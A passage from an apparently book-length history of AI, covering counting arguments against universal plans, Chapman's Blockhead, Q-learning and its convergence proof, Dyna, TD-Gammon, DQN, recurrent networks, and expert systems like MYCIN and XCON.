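4g + (2g + 1) · log₂(g + n) ≥ 2ⁿ

When g is very large, log₂(g + n) is not much less than n, so the left side is roughly 2gn and g must be about 2ⁿ/(2n). The formula overcounts, however, because renumbering the gates of a circuit changes its description but not what it does. Dividing by the g! possible numberings removes about half of the logarithm and raises the estimate to

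g ≈ 2ⁿ/n

Almost all tables need about this many gates. Shannon made a similar estimate for electrical switching circuits in 1949. Ginsberg gave the order of magnitude as 2ⁿ, and the extra factor of n makes little difference to his argument.

With 20 sensors, the table has 1,048,576 rows, which any modern computer can store. There are 2^1,048,576 possible tables, a number with 315,653 digits. By the first formula, circuits with 20,000 gates can produce at most 2^651,580 of them, which is fewer than one in every 2^396,000. A typical table needs about 52,000 gates by the improved estimate of 2ⁿ/n.

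With 300 yes/no sensors, the table has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ rows. A typical table of this size would need about 7 × 10⁸⁷ gates, tens of millions of times the number of atoms in the observable universe. Three hundred readings are few for a robot, since even an 18-by-18 black-and-white image contains 324 dots.

Allowing some mistakes does not help much. If the robot may choose the wrong action in a tenth of the rows, each circuit can serve for many similar tables, but a typical table still needs a little over half as many gates as it would with no mistakes. Ginsberg pointed out that reducing the number of actions does not help either, because even the choice between acting and doing nothing leads to the same exponential growth.

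The argument has a serious limitation, because a typical table looks like one filled in by tossing a coin for every row. A robot following such a table could learn nothing about one situation from any other, and useful behaviour is rarely like that. Suppose a robot with 300 sensors must act whenever an odd number of them give a yes. The full table for this rule has 2 × 10⁹⁰ rows, but a chain of 299 gates can calculate it. Circuits with up to a million gates can produce at most about 2^44,000,000 different tables. That is a vanishingly small fraction of all possible tables, but it still allows an enormous variety of behaviour, and we can't tell from the count whether the useful tables are included.

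Ginsberg saw part of this difficulty. A computer running a planning program is also a collection of gates, so the same counting argument might seem to prove that planning is impossible. He answered that people solve problems by "figuring out what to do", and he hoped programs could do the same in a reasonably predictable world. But if predictability can make a planner compact, it might make a universal plan compact too.

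Ginsberg used examples to argue that it would not. One was to stack nine blocks so that they spell "fruitcake". Nine blocks can form 9! = 362,880 different towers, not counting arrangements with several piles. Nilsson had found a universal plan for this task, but it needed special sensors that reported how much of the word was finished and which block to move next, and Ginsberg thought those sensors solved most of the problem. In another example, the baby keeps moving the first block while the robot fetches the second. A person would soon try something new, such as carrying both blocks at once or locking the baby in the bathroom. The best choice might depend on whose baby it was, and Ginsberg saw no reason to expect a short rule to cover all of this.

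### Chapman's answer

David Chapman replied in the same issue with *Penguins Can Make Cake* (1989). He and Philip Agre had built Pengi, a program that played a video game about a penguin, and Ginsberg had treated it as an approximate universal plan. Chapman denied that Pengi used plans at all. He also pointed out that the counting argument applies to any computation. It would also prove that vision is impossible because images have many pixels, or that a business cannot process its records. These tasks are feasible because they have structure. Many inputs never occur, and a program can treat large groups of the others alike.

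Chapman's answer also relied on memory. Ginsberg's universal plan chooses an action from the current readings alone, whereas Pengi keeps some information from one moment to the next. Memory can also reduce the circuitry in the robot that has to recognise an odd number of yeses. If the robot can read its 300 sensors one at a time, it needs only a single yes/no memory, which it reverses at every yes, and it can reuse one gate instead of using a chain of 299. Chapman cited a result by John Tsotsos that a small amount of memory can reduce the circuitry for certain visual tasks from exponential in the number of pixels to linear.

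Chapman then wrote a program for the fruitcake problem in a single day and called it Blockhead. Philosophers often use the same name for Block's machine, but the two work in almost opposite ways. Block's machine stores a reply for every possible history, while Chapman's program has no list of situations. It can copy any stack of blocks that it sees. Its central part is a circuit of 152 gates, which controls a simulated visual system with five movable markers. A marker works like a finger resting on one spot in the picture. To copy a stack, the program does the following:

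1. It puts a marker on the bottom block of the stack it is copying.
2. It finds another block with the same label and marks that one too.
3. If there are other blocks on top of the one it has found, it moves them to the table one at a time.
4. It adds the block to the new stack.
5. It moves the first marker up by one block. If the marker is now over empty space, the copy is complete. Otherwise, the program goes back to the second step.

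Chapman demonstrated the program with 45 blocks, which have 45! ≈ 10⁵⁶ possible arrangements, and said that it acted correctly in every one. The program can ignore almost all the differences between these arrangements. For example, when it has to clear a block, the labels of the blocks on top do not matter.

The figure of 152 gates understates the difficulty of the task because it leaves out the visual system. That system finds a block with a given label in one step, and in Chapman's simulation it read the blocks' positions directly from the computer's memory instead of interpreting an image. Ginsberg had complained about Nilsson's sensors for a similar reason. However, Chapman's markers could point at many things besides blocks, and they did not determine the program's next action. Even a slow search for a label would have to check at most 45 blocks each time, so Chapman was right that this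 problem does not lead to the explosion Ginsberg predicted, even when the visual system's work is counted.

The success is weaker evidence about general intelligence, because a person had worked out how to copy a stack and built the method into the circuit. Chapman admitted that Pengi was limited to one domain, did not improve with practice and could not cope with some kinds of novelty. He suggested that learning new skills from practice might fix all three faults, and he and Agre were already working on this.

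### Plans as caches

In the same exchange, Schoppers's *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches* (1989) compared a universal plan to a cache, a store of results that a computer can reuse instead of recalculating. A robot with a cache reacts faster on average but needs more memory. Schoppers accused Ginsberg of defending one extreme, in which the robot saves memory by taking longer to think. Schoppers rejected both extremes but argued for using more memory.

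*Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers* (Ginsberg, 1989) began with a distinction that Ginsberg thought both critics shared. A pure reactive plan specifies an action for every situation, while a caching plan covers only some situations and mainly stores the results of earlier planning. His original article had criticized the pure kind and had accepted that an agent could prepare for every reasonably likely event. But he doubted that caching addressed the main difficulty. By his account, Schoppers had shown that arranging stored plans as a decision tree cut the time needed to find the right plan by about 30%. Ginsberg expected most of the computing time to be spent when the robot had no stored plan for its situation and had to work out what to do.

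Five years later, Schoppers's *Estimating Reaction Plan Size* (1994) criticised the counting argument for treating the sensors as independent, when in most worlds many combinations of readings are impossible. If block A is on block B, for example, B cannot also be on A. Schoppers counted only the w states the world can be in, and found that the average plan should grow in proportion to w/log w, which is the familiar 2ⁿ/n when all 2ⁿ combinations are possible. A blocks world with N blocks has about N^N states, but the universal plans he examined grew only as N³. For nine blocks, N^N is about 387 million and N³ is 729.

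He attributed the difference to variables. The rule "if anything is on x, remove it" applies to every block, so the plan does not need a separate copy of the rule for each one. The blocking rule in noughts and crosses covers many positions for the same reason. Schoppers derived a general estimate for the size of a plan with variables:

(w/log w)^(1/k), where k = log_p(p + (b − 1)v)

Here p is the number of conditions an action requires, v is the number of those conditions that introduce a new variable, and b is the number of objects each variable can stand for. With no variables, v is 0 and k is 1, so the estimate stays the same. For example, with nine blocks and three conditions per action, one of which introduces a variable, w/log₂ w is about 13.6 million, k is about 2.18, and the estimate falls to about 1,850. These are growth rates, not exact sizes, but they show how much a few general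 rules can save when the same relations hold between many objects.

### Small, fast plans that always succeed

Schoppers had shown that some useful plans are small. In *On the Size of Reactive Plans* (1996), Peter Jonsson and Christer Bäckström proved it very unlikely that all of them can be. They required a universal plan to suggest only actions the robot can carry out, to announce success exactly when the robot has reached its goal, and to lead the robot to the goal in a finite number of steps whenever the goal is reachable from the current state. They counted a plan as small and fast if its memory and running time grew no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

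According to their theorem, no method can provide such plans for every planning problem unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. The polynomial hierarchy is a series of increasingly difficult classes of computational problems. Most theorists believe that these classes are distinct, and a collapse would make all the classes above a certain level the same.

Their proof turns a well-known logic puzzle into a planning problem. The puzzle is to choose true or false for each variable so that every clause in a list, such as "x or not-y or z", is true. With n variables there are at most (2n)³ = 8n³ possible clauses. In the planning version, one kind of action sets a variable to true or false, and another ticks a clause that the chosen values make true. The goal is to have every possible clause ticked. Clauses that are not in a given puzzle start out ticked, so all puzzles with n variables share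 the same actions and goal and differ only in the starting state.

A universal plan has to work from every starting state, so one plan would solve all these puzzles. No solution needs more than 8n³ + 2n steps, which is 8,020 for ten variables. If the plan were small and fast, following it for that many steps would quickly show whether any puzzle had a solution. Richard Karp and Richard Lipton had already proved that the hierarchy would collapse if such a small, fast mechanism existed for every n.

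The result avoids the main weakness of the counting argument because it concerns an orderly family of problems rather than tables filled in at random. No method, whether hand-programming or training on reward, could produce a small, fast policy that always succeeds on these problems. But the theorem requires success from every starting state where success is possible. A policy that fails on a few difficult puzzles may still be very useful, and Jonsson and Bäckström warned against reading their result too negatively. For instance, if a program can find the shortest solution quickly, a small and fast universal plan does exist.

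The task is easy if the designer gives up either small size or speed. The designer can work out the best action for every state in advance and store the answers in a decision tree, which is fast to use but exponentially large. Or the robot can run a planner at every step, carry out the first action of the shortest solution, and then plan again. This takes little memory but may take exponentially long. If the tree and the planner break ties between equally short solutions the same way, they choose the same action in every state. The solutions must be the shortest because a planner that allowed detours might switch a light on at one step, switch it off at the next, and never reach the goal.

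Adding memory does not seem to remove the general obstacle. Jonsson and Bäckström described Bart Selman's brief study of universal plans with an internal state as not encouraging, although Chapman had shown how useful memory can be on a particular problem. In *Towards Efficient Universal Planning*, a later version of the paper, Jonsson, Haslum and Bäckström allowed the plan to make random choices and proved that small, fast plans of this kind exist for a restricted but still difficult class of problems. In their experiments, neither their random planner nor Graphplan, an established planner without random choices, was consistently faster.

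### Every agent defines a table

Ginsberg began his attack by assuming that some fixed universal plan described the behaviour of whatever agent the designer was building. The assumption holds for any agent that always acts the same way given the same starting condition and inputs. He disputed only whether the agent should store this plan or calculate each action as needed.

The reason is simple. Let m₀ be the internal state of a machine when somebody switches it on, and let x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on be its sensory inputs. At each step the machine updates its state by a rule U and chooses an action by a rule G:

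mₜ = U(mₜ₋₁, xₜ)

aₜ = G(mₜ)

The first action is G(U(m₀, x₁)), which depends only on x₁ because m₀ is fixed. The second is G(U(U(m₀, x₁), x₂)), which depends only on x₁ and x₂. In the same way, every later action depends only on the inputs up to that point. The machine's behaviour could therefore be written as a table that lists every possible history of inputs with the action that follows it.

A person writes U and G in a hard-coded program, while in a network that has finished training they depend on the learned parameters. The table exists in both cases. It also exists for a machine that is still learning, if mₜ includes the current parameters and the inputs include the reward signal. The same is true of a machine that makes random choices, if its random numbers count as inputs.

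The Logic Theorist, Chapman's program, a planner that computes for an hour before every move and a trained machine each define such a table. Adding memory can make a machine much smaller but the table of its behaviour much larger, because the table then needs a row for every history of readings, not just every current reading. No physical machine with 300 independent yes/no inputs could store all the rows.

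## 1988–2015: from tables to trained networks

A table of behaviour can be easy to define but too large for any machine to store. Researchers who trained machines by reward met this problem in practice. By the early 1990s they had a good method for filling in a table and a proof that it worked, but only for tables small enough to store and to visit entry by entry. Over the next two decades they replaced the tables with neural networks, which could handle backgammon and video games, but the proof did not cover them.

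### Q-learning

In 1987 Christopher Watkins, who was working on expert systems at a Philips laboratory in England, met Richard Sutton at a workshop. In *Turing Award 2025*, a short memoir, Watkins recalls that Sutton gave him a 1983 paper on learning to balance a pole, the same task that Michie and Chambers had set their BOXES program. Watkins found the theory he wanted in a 1962 textbook on dynamic programming, a way of calculating the best policy when the structure of the world is fully known. He wondered whether an animal that didn't know the structure of its world could learn the best policy from experience. In his 1989 thesis he presented Q-learning, a method for doing this.

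Q-learning keeps a table with one number, Q(s, a), for each situation s and action a. The number estimates the total reward that the agent will collect if it takes action a in situation s and acts as well as possible afterwards. Later rewards count for less, because each step of delay multiplies them by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. After every action the agent observes the reward r and the new situation s′, and changes one entry:

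Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · [r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here α is the learning rate, and max Q(s′, a′) is the highest number in the row for the new situation. The noughts-and-crosses player followed a similar rule without the max term, so it could learn only after the game ended.

Suppose the old value is 2, the reward is 1, the best value in the next situation is 5, the learning rate is 0.1 and the discount factor is 0.9. The target is 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5, which is 3.5 more than the old value. The new value is therefore 2 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 2.35, and every other entry stays the same.

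The extra term lets the effect of a reward spread backwards. Humphrys, in *Reinforcement Learning*, explains this with Watkins's example of an animal that reaches a waterhole. Suppose the animal walks from a cave to a rock, then to a tree, then to the water, which is worth 10. All the entries start at 0, and the learning rate is 1. On the first trip, only the entry for the last step changes, to 10. On the second trip, the entry for the step from the rock to the tree rises to 0.9 × 10 = 9, and on the third, the entry for the step from the cave to the rock rises to 8.1. The animal now sets off in the right direction from the cave, although it cannot predict where any of its steps will lead.

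Q-learning is model-free, meaning it uses no explicit model of how the world responds to actions. It comes closer than any other method in this history to the machine in the old argument, which uses a table acquired through reward to map sensory conditions to actions.

### When the table converges

Watkins's thesis contained only a sketch of a proof, and Peter Dayan, then a graduate student in Edinburgh, pointed out a gap in it. Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, closed the gap. They proved that the numbers in the table converge to the correct values with probability 1 under these conditions:

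- There are finitely many situations and actions, and the table has a separate entry for each pair.
- The chances of each reward and each next situation depend only on the current situation and action, and do not change over time.
- The rewards stay within fixed limits, and the discount factor is below 1.
- The agent tries every action in every situation infinitely often.
- For each entry, the learning rates add up to infinity, but their squares add up to a finite number.

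The sequence 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on meets the last condition, since its sum grows without limit while the sum of its squares is about 1.64. The infinite sum lets an entry move as far as needed from a bad starting value. The finite sum of squares makes later changes small enough for lucky and unlucky results to average out. A constant rate of 0.1 doesn't meet the condition, so the entries would keep fluctuating in a world where outcomes are partly random.

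The proof uses an imaginary card game. Each card records the situation, action, reward, next situation and learning rate from one experience, and the cards are stacked with the newest on top. To take an action, the player goes down the deck to the first card with the current situation and that action, then tosses a biased coin whose probability of heads is the card's learning rate. On heads, the player collects the card's reward, moves to its next situation and continues with only the older cards. On tails, the player throws the card away and looks for an older match. A player who runs out of cards receives the starting value for that situation and action.

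Watkins and Dayan showed that the values in the Q-table are always exactly the best achievable in a card game whose deck is made up of the agent's experiences so far. As the deck grows, the odds in the game approach those in the real world, so the values in the table approach the best achievable in the real world.

No agent can try every action infinitely often. Humphrys observes that the action with the highest value is usually the best one long before the values settle, but an agent still has to try enough actions to reach that point. Watkins gives the example of a grid of 500 by 500 squares in which the agent makes a random move one time in ten. The values spread slowly outwards from the target, and the agent falls into habitual paths that are not the shortest. He concludes that reinforcement learning, the usual name for learning from reward, "only provides half an algorithm", the other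 half being a way to decide what to try.

### Dyna: learning from imagined experience

Sutton, then at GTE Laboratories, found a way to reduce the number of real visits. In 1990 he described Dyna, a family of designs in which the agent also learns a model of the world and practises in it. In the version that uses Q-learning, the agent repeats this loop:

1. It takes an action in the real world and observes the reward and the next situation.
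2. It updates the entry for that action by the Q-learning rule.
3. It records in its model what the action led to.
4. It picks k situations and actions, looks up in the model what would happen, and applies the same learning rule to these imagined results.

Sutton, in *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, tested a related version on a six-by-nine-square maze, with a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else. An agent that used a model to imagine 100 steps for every real one had generally found the shortest path by its fourth trip, while an agent without a model took far longer. Halfway through the second trip, the agent without a model had learned only the last step before the goal, as the animal had after its first visit to the water. The agent with a model had worked out what to do in much of the maze.

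Sutton then changed the maze during the experiment. When he blocked a short path and opened a longer one, the Q-learning versions found the new route after about 800 steps, while the version from the first experiment earned almost no further reward. When he opened a shortcut and left the old path in place, the only version to find it was one that received a bonus for actions it had not tried for a long time. The bonus slightly reduced the reward that version earned while the maze stayed the same.

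All these experiments used tables, and the agent still chose each real move from its stored policy. But much of what it stored came from planning, so an agent trained by reward can do more than react. Dyna thus combined the two sides of the universal-plans dispute, much as Schoppers had suggested when he compared a plan to a cache.

A model also makes it easier to change goals. Lin (1993), in *Reinforcement Learning for Robots Using Neural Networks*, acknowledged that an agent may need a new policy for every new goal, whereas a traditional planner can pursue many goals with the same machinery. A model learned during one task can reduce the practice needed for the next. But Lin also warned that a robot could waste a lot of time modelling features of the world that are irrelevant to its task.

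### From separate entries to shared parameters

A table is of little use if situations rarely recur. Teaching notes from Dublin City University give the example of an agent with a finely graded sensor. After some experience, its table has rows for readings of 313.4009, 313.7562 and 313.7564, but the next reading is 313.3170, which has no row. The problem is much worse with a camera, because a slight change in the light alters thousands of pixels at once.

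Function approximation, which Samuel had used for checkers, removes the separate rows. The agent calculates Q(s, a) from shared parameters w and changes each parameter in proportion to its influence on the answer:

w ← w + α · [target − Q(s, a)] · ∂Q/∂w

Suppose a robot estimates the value of driving forward as w₀ + w₁d, where d is its distance from a wall in metres. Both parameters start at 0 and the learning rate is 0.1. At 2 metres the target is 1, so w₀ rises by 0.1 × 1 × 1 = 0.1 and w₁ by 0.1 × 1 × 2 = 0.2. This one update changes the estimate at every distance. At 2 metres it is now 0.5. At 2.1 metres, where the robot has never been, it is 0.52, which is probably sensible. At 10 metres it is 2.1, which the robot's experience at 2 metres does not justify.

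These side effects remove the guarantee of convergence. Watkins had already shown in his thesis that Q-learning may fail to converge without a table. In a standard example, the estimated values of two situations, A and B, are w and 2w, where w is the only parameter. A always leads to B, and every reward is 0, so the correct value of w is 0. Suppose w starts at 1, with a learning rate of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.9. After a move from A to B, the target is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, so w rises to 1.08. This also raises the value of B, and therefore the next target. Each further update from A multiplies w by 1.08, and after 100 updates w is about 2,200.

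In a table, the entry for A would have moved towards a fixed number. Learning from B often enough also keeps w from growing. If the run ends at B with no further reward, each update from B multiplies w by 0.6, which cancels the growth from six updates at A. An agent that follows its own policy goes through B every time it leaves A, so w shrinks to 0. The problem arises when the agent learns from some other selection of experiences.

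In the lecture slides *Off-policy methods with approximation*, Sutton describes a "deadly triad" of function approximation, learning one estimate from another, and learning about one policy from experience that a different policy produced. Any two of these are safe together, but with all three the parameters may diverge to infinity.

### TD-Gammon

The first major success of reward learning with a neural network was at backgammon, in which players roll dice and race their pieces around a board. The game has more than 10²⁰ positions, too many for a table. Looking far ahead is also impractical, because 21 different dice rolls with about 20 legal moves each give several hundred possibilities for every turn. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes a program that relied mainly on judging positions well.

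Gerald Tesauro's network takes in a position and estimates the chances of each possible result. To choose a move, the program scores every position that it could reach with the current roll and picks the best. It plays both sides itself, starting from random weights, and after each move it changes the weights by

Δw = α · (Yₜ₊₁ − Yₜ) · Σ λ^(t−k) · ∂Yₖ/∂w

where Yₜ is the estimate at move t and the sum runs over all the moves k up to t. As in Samuel's program, the error is the difference between successive estimates. If the estimated chance of winning rises from 60% to 70% after a move, the rule raises the estimate for the earlier position and, to a lesser extent, for the positions before it. With λ = 0.5, the correction for a position three moves earlier has an eighth of the weight. At the end of the game the actual result takes the place of Yₜ₊₁.

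Tesauro did not expect random play to teach the network much, since the first games lasted hundreds or even thousands of moves instead of the usual 50 or 60. But within a few thousand games it had learned to hit exposed pieces and protect its own. After 200,000 games, a network with 40 internal units and only the raw board as input was about as strong as Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program, which had learned from expert games using hand-made features. At 55 moves a game, 200,000 games contain about 11 million positions, roughly one in every ten trillion possible positions, so the network must have been applying what it learned to positions that had not come up in training.

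Tesauro then added Neurogammon's features to the network, which made it much stronger than any previous program. Against leading human players, version 1.0 lost 13 points over 51 games, version 2.0 lost 7 over 38, and version 2.1 lost 1 over 40. Version 2.0 also added a short search, and a formula from the 1970s handled decisions about doubling the stakes. The best versions were therefore partly hand-written, but the features alone do not explain their strength, because Neurogammon had the same ones.

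TD-Gammon led experts to a better way of playing certain opening rolls. For thirty years almost all of them had moved a checker from the 6 point to the 5 point, which left it exposed, and a program hand-written from their knowledge would have done the same. TD-Gammon's analysis favoured moving a checker from the back of the board instead, and by 1995 this had become the normal choice.

The program played this well even though its estimates were often wrong by a tenth of a point or more. Tesauro explained that the moves available on one turn lead to similar positions, for which the network makes similar errors. If two positions are really worth 0.30 and 0.25 and the network scores them 0.42 and 0.37, it still picks the better one. A half-trained table lacks this advantage because its errors for neighbouring positions are unrelated.

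Backgammon also suited the method. The dice rolls expose the learner to a wide variety of positions, and a small change on the board usually changes the chance of winning only slightly. Early attempts to repeat the success in chess, Go and checkers went less well, and many researchers concluded that backgammon was a special case.

### DQN and the Atari games

Eighteen years later, *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) made a much stronger case for the general method. The team, at the London company DeepMind, trained networks to play video games for the Atari 2600, a 1970s console. Their deep Q-network, or DQN, receives the screen image and the score, but no description of the game's objects or rules.

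The program shrinks each frame to 84 by 84 grey pixels and gives the network the last four frames together, because a single frame does not show which way a ball is moving. The early layers are convolutional. They slide the same small grids of weights across the whole picture, so what the network learns about a ball in one corner applies to the rest of the screen. The last layer gives one Q-value for each combination of joystick position and button.

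Training reduces the square of the familiar Q-learning error:

[r + γ · max Q(s′, a′; θ⁻) − Q(s, a; θ)]²

Here θ stands for the current parameters and θ⁻ for an earlier version of them. Because successive frames are nearly identical, the program stores the most recent million and draws 32 at random for each update, rather than learning from frames in the order they arrive. Lin had developed this technique, called experience replay, for robots. Replay also prevents a feedback loop in which an agent that currently prefers moving left sees mostly the left side of the screen and learns only about that side.

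Each network trained on 10 million frames, about 46 hours of play at normal speed. The human expert in the comparison had practised each game for about two hours. The table gives average scores for the networks and the earlier learning methods, and the expert's median score.

| Game | Random play | Best earlier linear method | DQN | Human expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 354 | 1,743 | 4,092 | 7,456 |
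| Breakout | 1.2 | 6 | 168 | 31 |
| Enduro | 0 | 159 | 470 | 368 |
| Pong | −20.4 | −17 | 20 | −3 |
| Q*bert | 157 | 960 | 1,952 | 18,900 |
| Seaquest | 110 | 723 | 1,705 | 28,010 |
| Space Invaders | 179 | 271 | 581 | 3,690 |

DQN beat the earlier linear methods at all seven games and a human player at three. Mnih and colleagues attributed its poor scores at Q*bert, Seaquest and Space Invaders to the longer strategies these games require.

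People still made some choices by hand. Mnih and colleagues counted every gain in score as 1 and every loss as −1 so that one learning rate would suit all the games, but the network then could not distinguish large gains from small ones. To save time, they had the agent choose an action only on every fourth frame. This made the enemy's blinking lasers invisible in Space Invaders, so they used every third frame for that game.

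In 2015 DeepMind published a larger version and tested it on 49 games. It had three convolutional layers and calculated its targets with a frozen copy of the network, which it replaced only occasionally (*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, 2026). *From Pixels to Actions* (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015) reported that it beat previous learning methods at 43 of the games and reached more than 75% of a professional tester's level at over half. In Breakout, where the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball, it learned to dig a tunnel at one side so that the ball would bounce around behind the wall. It scored nothing at Montezuma's Revenge, which requires a long series of correct moves before the first reward. Random joystick movements almost never get that far, so the program had no rewards to learn from.

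DQN combines all three parts of the deadly triad, yet Mnih and colleagues saw no runaway values. *Deep Reinforcement Learning And The Deadly Triad* (van Hasselt, Doron, Strub and colleagues, 2018) studies the triad's effects in deep Q-networks, because the success of several algorithms that combine the three parts suggested at least a partial gap in researchers' understanding. Josiah Hanna offers a partial explanation in a lecture at the University of Wisconsin–Madison: each part is a matter of degree. A frozen copy of the network weakens the link between an estimate and its own target, and a larger network spreads the effects of each experience more selectively, but neither restores the guarantee that a table has.

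DQN showed that the same design and learning rule could work for dozens of games, but a separate network had to be trained for each game. *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained for one game could not play another well.

### More inputs than parameters

DQN also provides a good test of the comparison with a lookup table. Each input consists of 84 × 84 × 4 = 28,224 pixel values, and each value can have 256 levels. The number of possible inputs is

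256^28,224 ≈ 10^67,970

The 2015 network has about 1.7 million parameters, too few to hold a separate entry for each input. If each parameter takes four bytes, the network occupies about 6.8 million bytes, which is only enough space for raw copies of 240 inputs.

The number of possible inputs exaggerates the contrast, because nearly all of them are meaningless specks that no game would display. A fairer guide to how many situations a game can contain is the number of states of the console's 128 bytes of working memory, about 10³⁰⁸. That is still far more than the network's 1.7 million parameters. DeepMind trained each of the 2015 networks on about 50 million frames, so even the frames a network had seen outnumbered its parameters.

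The counting argument implies that a network that small can represent only a tiny fraction of all possible tables, so its success at many games means that good play at those games has a lot of exploitable structure. The network might use that structure by calculating something like the path of the ball, or by storing compressed traces of typical screens and responding to whichever one the current screen most resembles. Researchers could not tell which from the sizes alone, so they had to look inside trained networks.

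### Networks with memory

Because DQN sees only four frames, it cannot act on anything that happened earlier unless there is still some sign of it on the screen. Lin had studied robots with the same problem, and one of his remedies was a recurrent network, which feeds some of its own output back in at the next step. In its simplest form it calculates

hₜ = f(W·hₜ₋₁ + U·xₜ)

where xₜ is the current input, hₜ is the network's internal state, f is a fixed function, and W and U contain the weights. The weights stay the same from step to step while the state changes, much as a program stays the same while the contents of a computer's memory change.

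A small recurrent network can detect whether the number of yeses is odd. It reads one sensor at a time, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, and keeps a state h that starts at 0. One unit switches on if h + x is at least 1, where x is the current reading, and another switches on only if h + x is 2. The new h is 1 if the first unit is on and the second is off, and 0 otherwise. For the readings yes, yes, no, yes, the state goes 1, 0, 0, 1, and the final 1 indicates an odd number. The network needs only six weights and three thresholds for a sequence of any length.

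These nine numbers do the same job as the instruction "reverse the memory at every yes". A person could choose them, or training could find them, and the resulting network would be the same. Jürgen Schmidhuber, who helped to develop recurrent networks, describes a network's weights as its program. Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved in the 1990s that a recurrent network can carry out any computation that a computer can, if its units store numbers with unlimited precision. Real networks have limited precision, just as real computers have limited memory. The third premise of the old argument, that training produces a different kind of thing from a program, is therefore wrong, at least about what recurrent networks can be.

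Training may not find every function that a network can represent. Tesauro noted that a network with enough internal units can approximate any continuous function as closely as anyone likes, but that training usually reaches only a local optimum, a setting that no small change improves. In the example with situations A and B, the correct setting was w = 0, and the learning rule moved steadily away from it. DQN's size would not prevent a similar network from storing a good opening for Montezuma's Revenge, but DQN never came across one during training.

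The odd-number problem is hard to learn for a different reason. If the 300 readings are random, a network that uses only 299 of them does no better than chance, so training provides almost no signal that the network is close to the answer. Starting with sequences of two or three readings makes the task much easier, but a person has to choose that training order.

Long sequences make training difficult even when partial answers help. To correct a weight for something that happened 100 steps ago, training has to pass the error back through every step in between. If each step multiplies the error by 0.9, less than 0.003% of it remains, and if each step multiplies it by 1.1, it grows almost 14,000-fold. Sepp Hochreiter analysed this problem in 1991, and in 1997 he and Schmidhuber published a remedy called long short-term memory. Its cells carry their contents from one step to the next almost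 unchanged, so an error can travel back through them without fading, and learned gates control what enters and leaves each cell. Ordinary recurrent networks could already represent programs that remember something for hundreds of steps, but training rarely found them until people redesigned the architecture by hand.

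## 2009–2016: the case against writing intelligence by hand

In August 2011, two years before the first DQN results, members of the newsgroup comp.ai.philosophy discussed why nobody had yet built a machine with general intelligence. Curt Welch, an engineer who had worked on the problem as a hobby since the 1970s, thought researchers had put most of their effort into the wrong design. His posts set out in detail the old argument against writing intelligence by hand, when its supporters had little to show except TD-Gammon.

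### The missing algorithm

Welch guessed that about 95% of the work in artificial intelligence over the previous sixty years had gone into hard-coded modules that each copied a small part of what people learn, such as playing chess or driving a car. He thought engineers could never write the whole by hand, because the parameters of a trained network interact in ways too complex for anyone to work out. He believed the brain was also a trained machine. In his view, the psychologist B. F. Skinner's work on how reward and punishment shape behaviour had already identified what human intelligence is, and engineers only had to find out how to build it.

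In *What is the main problem with learning in AI?* (Venzke, 2010), Welch answered that most algorithms for learning from reward still relied on tables, which were useless for a game as large as Go. In 2011 he added that a robot's sensors reveal only a small part of its surroundings, so it must also act on incomplete information. He wanted a general method that could learn in such a world, in real time, as fast as a person.

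Welch thought TD-Gammon had taken the first of two steps. It could generalise, but he believed people had supplied most of the abstractions it needed to do so. A general learner would also have to find its own abstractions, and he expected it to do this by detecting correlations between its sensory signals and recoding the signals to remove them. He underrated TD-Gammon, whose first version had done well without hand-made features. DQN later learned its own features too, although it did so by reducing its errors in predicting reward.

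Welch did compare the brain to a lookup system. The current sensory data are the context, he wrote, and the behaviour is the answer that the system looks up. But he likened it to a hologram rather than a memory with one item at each location, because it stores a kind of average of everything the machine has experienced, weighted by similarity to the present. He gave no formula. A simple one that fits his description is

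value(a) = (k₁r₁ + k₂r₂ + … + kₙrₙ) / (k₁ + k₂ + … + kₙ)

where each r is the reward that followed action a on some earlier occasion and each k measures how closely that occasion resembles the present one. Suppose a robot has pushed three doors, with rewards of 1, 1 and −1, and the similarities to the door in front of it are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1. The value of pushing is (0.9 + 0.6 − 0.1)/1.6, or about 0.88, although the robot has never met this door. A plain table has no entry for it. Welch's comparison therefore describes function approximation, and Block's objection to a machine that only repeats lines from a list does not apply to it directly.

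Welch expected success to come suddenly, and he used sorting to explain why. Bubble sort, a simple method of sorting a list, takes about n² steps for n items, while better methods take about n · log₂ n. For a million items, that is a trillion steps against about 20 million. Welch claimed that learning algorithms were still at the bubble-sort stage, and that no gradual series of improvements connects bubble sort to the better methods. The second claim is not quite right even for sorting. In 1959 Donald Shell published a method that, with well-chosen settings, needs no more than about n^1.5 steps, or a billion for a million items.

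Welch also thought computers were already fast enough. Welch (2006) attributed the gap between brains and computers to design, and estimated that anyone who understood the design could mass-produce artificial brains for less than $10,000 each. In 2011 he said the missing algorithm would take only a handful of lines, and that hardware from fifty years earlier could have run a convincing demonstration at about the level of a rat. DQN is evidence against this. Its learning rule dated from 1989, and experience replay and convolutional layers were about as old. Much of what had changed since then was the computing power available to train it.

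### What hand-writing achieved

Welch offered little evidence for his claim about the limits of authors, but some comes from expert systems, which are programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe developed at Stanford in the 1970s, used about 500 rules to identify bacteria and choose antibiotics. One rule stated, roughly, that if an organism is rod-shaped, does not hold a particular stain and grows without oxygen, there is some evidence (0.6 on a scale up to 1) that it belongs to the genus *Bacteroides*. In a test published in 1979, eight specialists assessed treatments for ten patients with meningitis. They approved 65% of MYCIN's choices and between 42.5% and 62.5% of those made by each of five members of Stanford's medical faculty. Hospitals never adopted MYCIN for routine use.

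Digital Equipment Corporation relied on an expert system, John McDermott's XCON, to check computer orders and work out which parts each machine needed. By 1986 XCON had processed some 80,000 orders with an accuracy of 95% to 98%, and it was saving the company an estimated $25 million a year. But it had grown from about 750 rules to 6,200 by 1987, and its maintainers expected to change about half of them every year as the products changed. None of this work would have helped anyone write MYCIN, whose rules covered a different subject.

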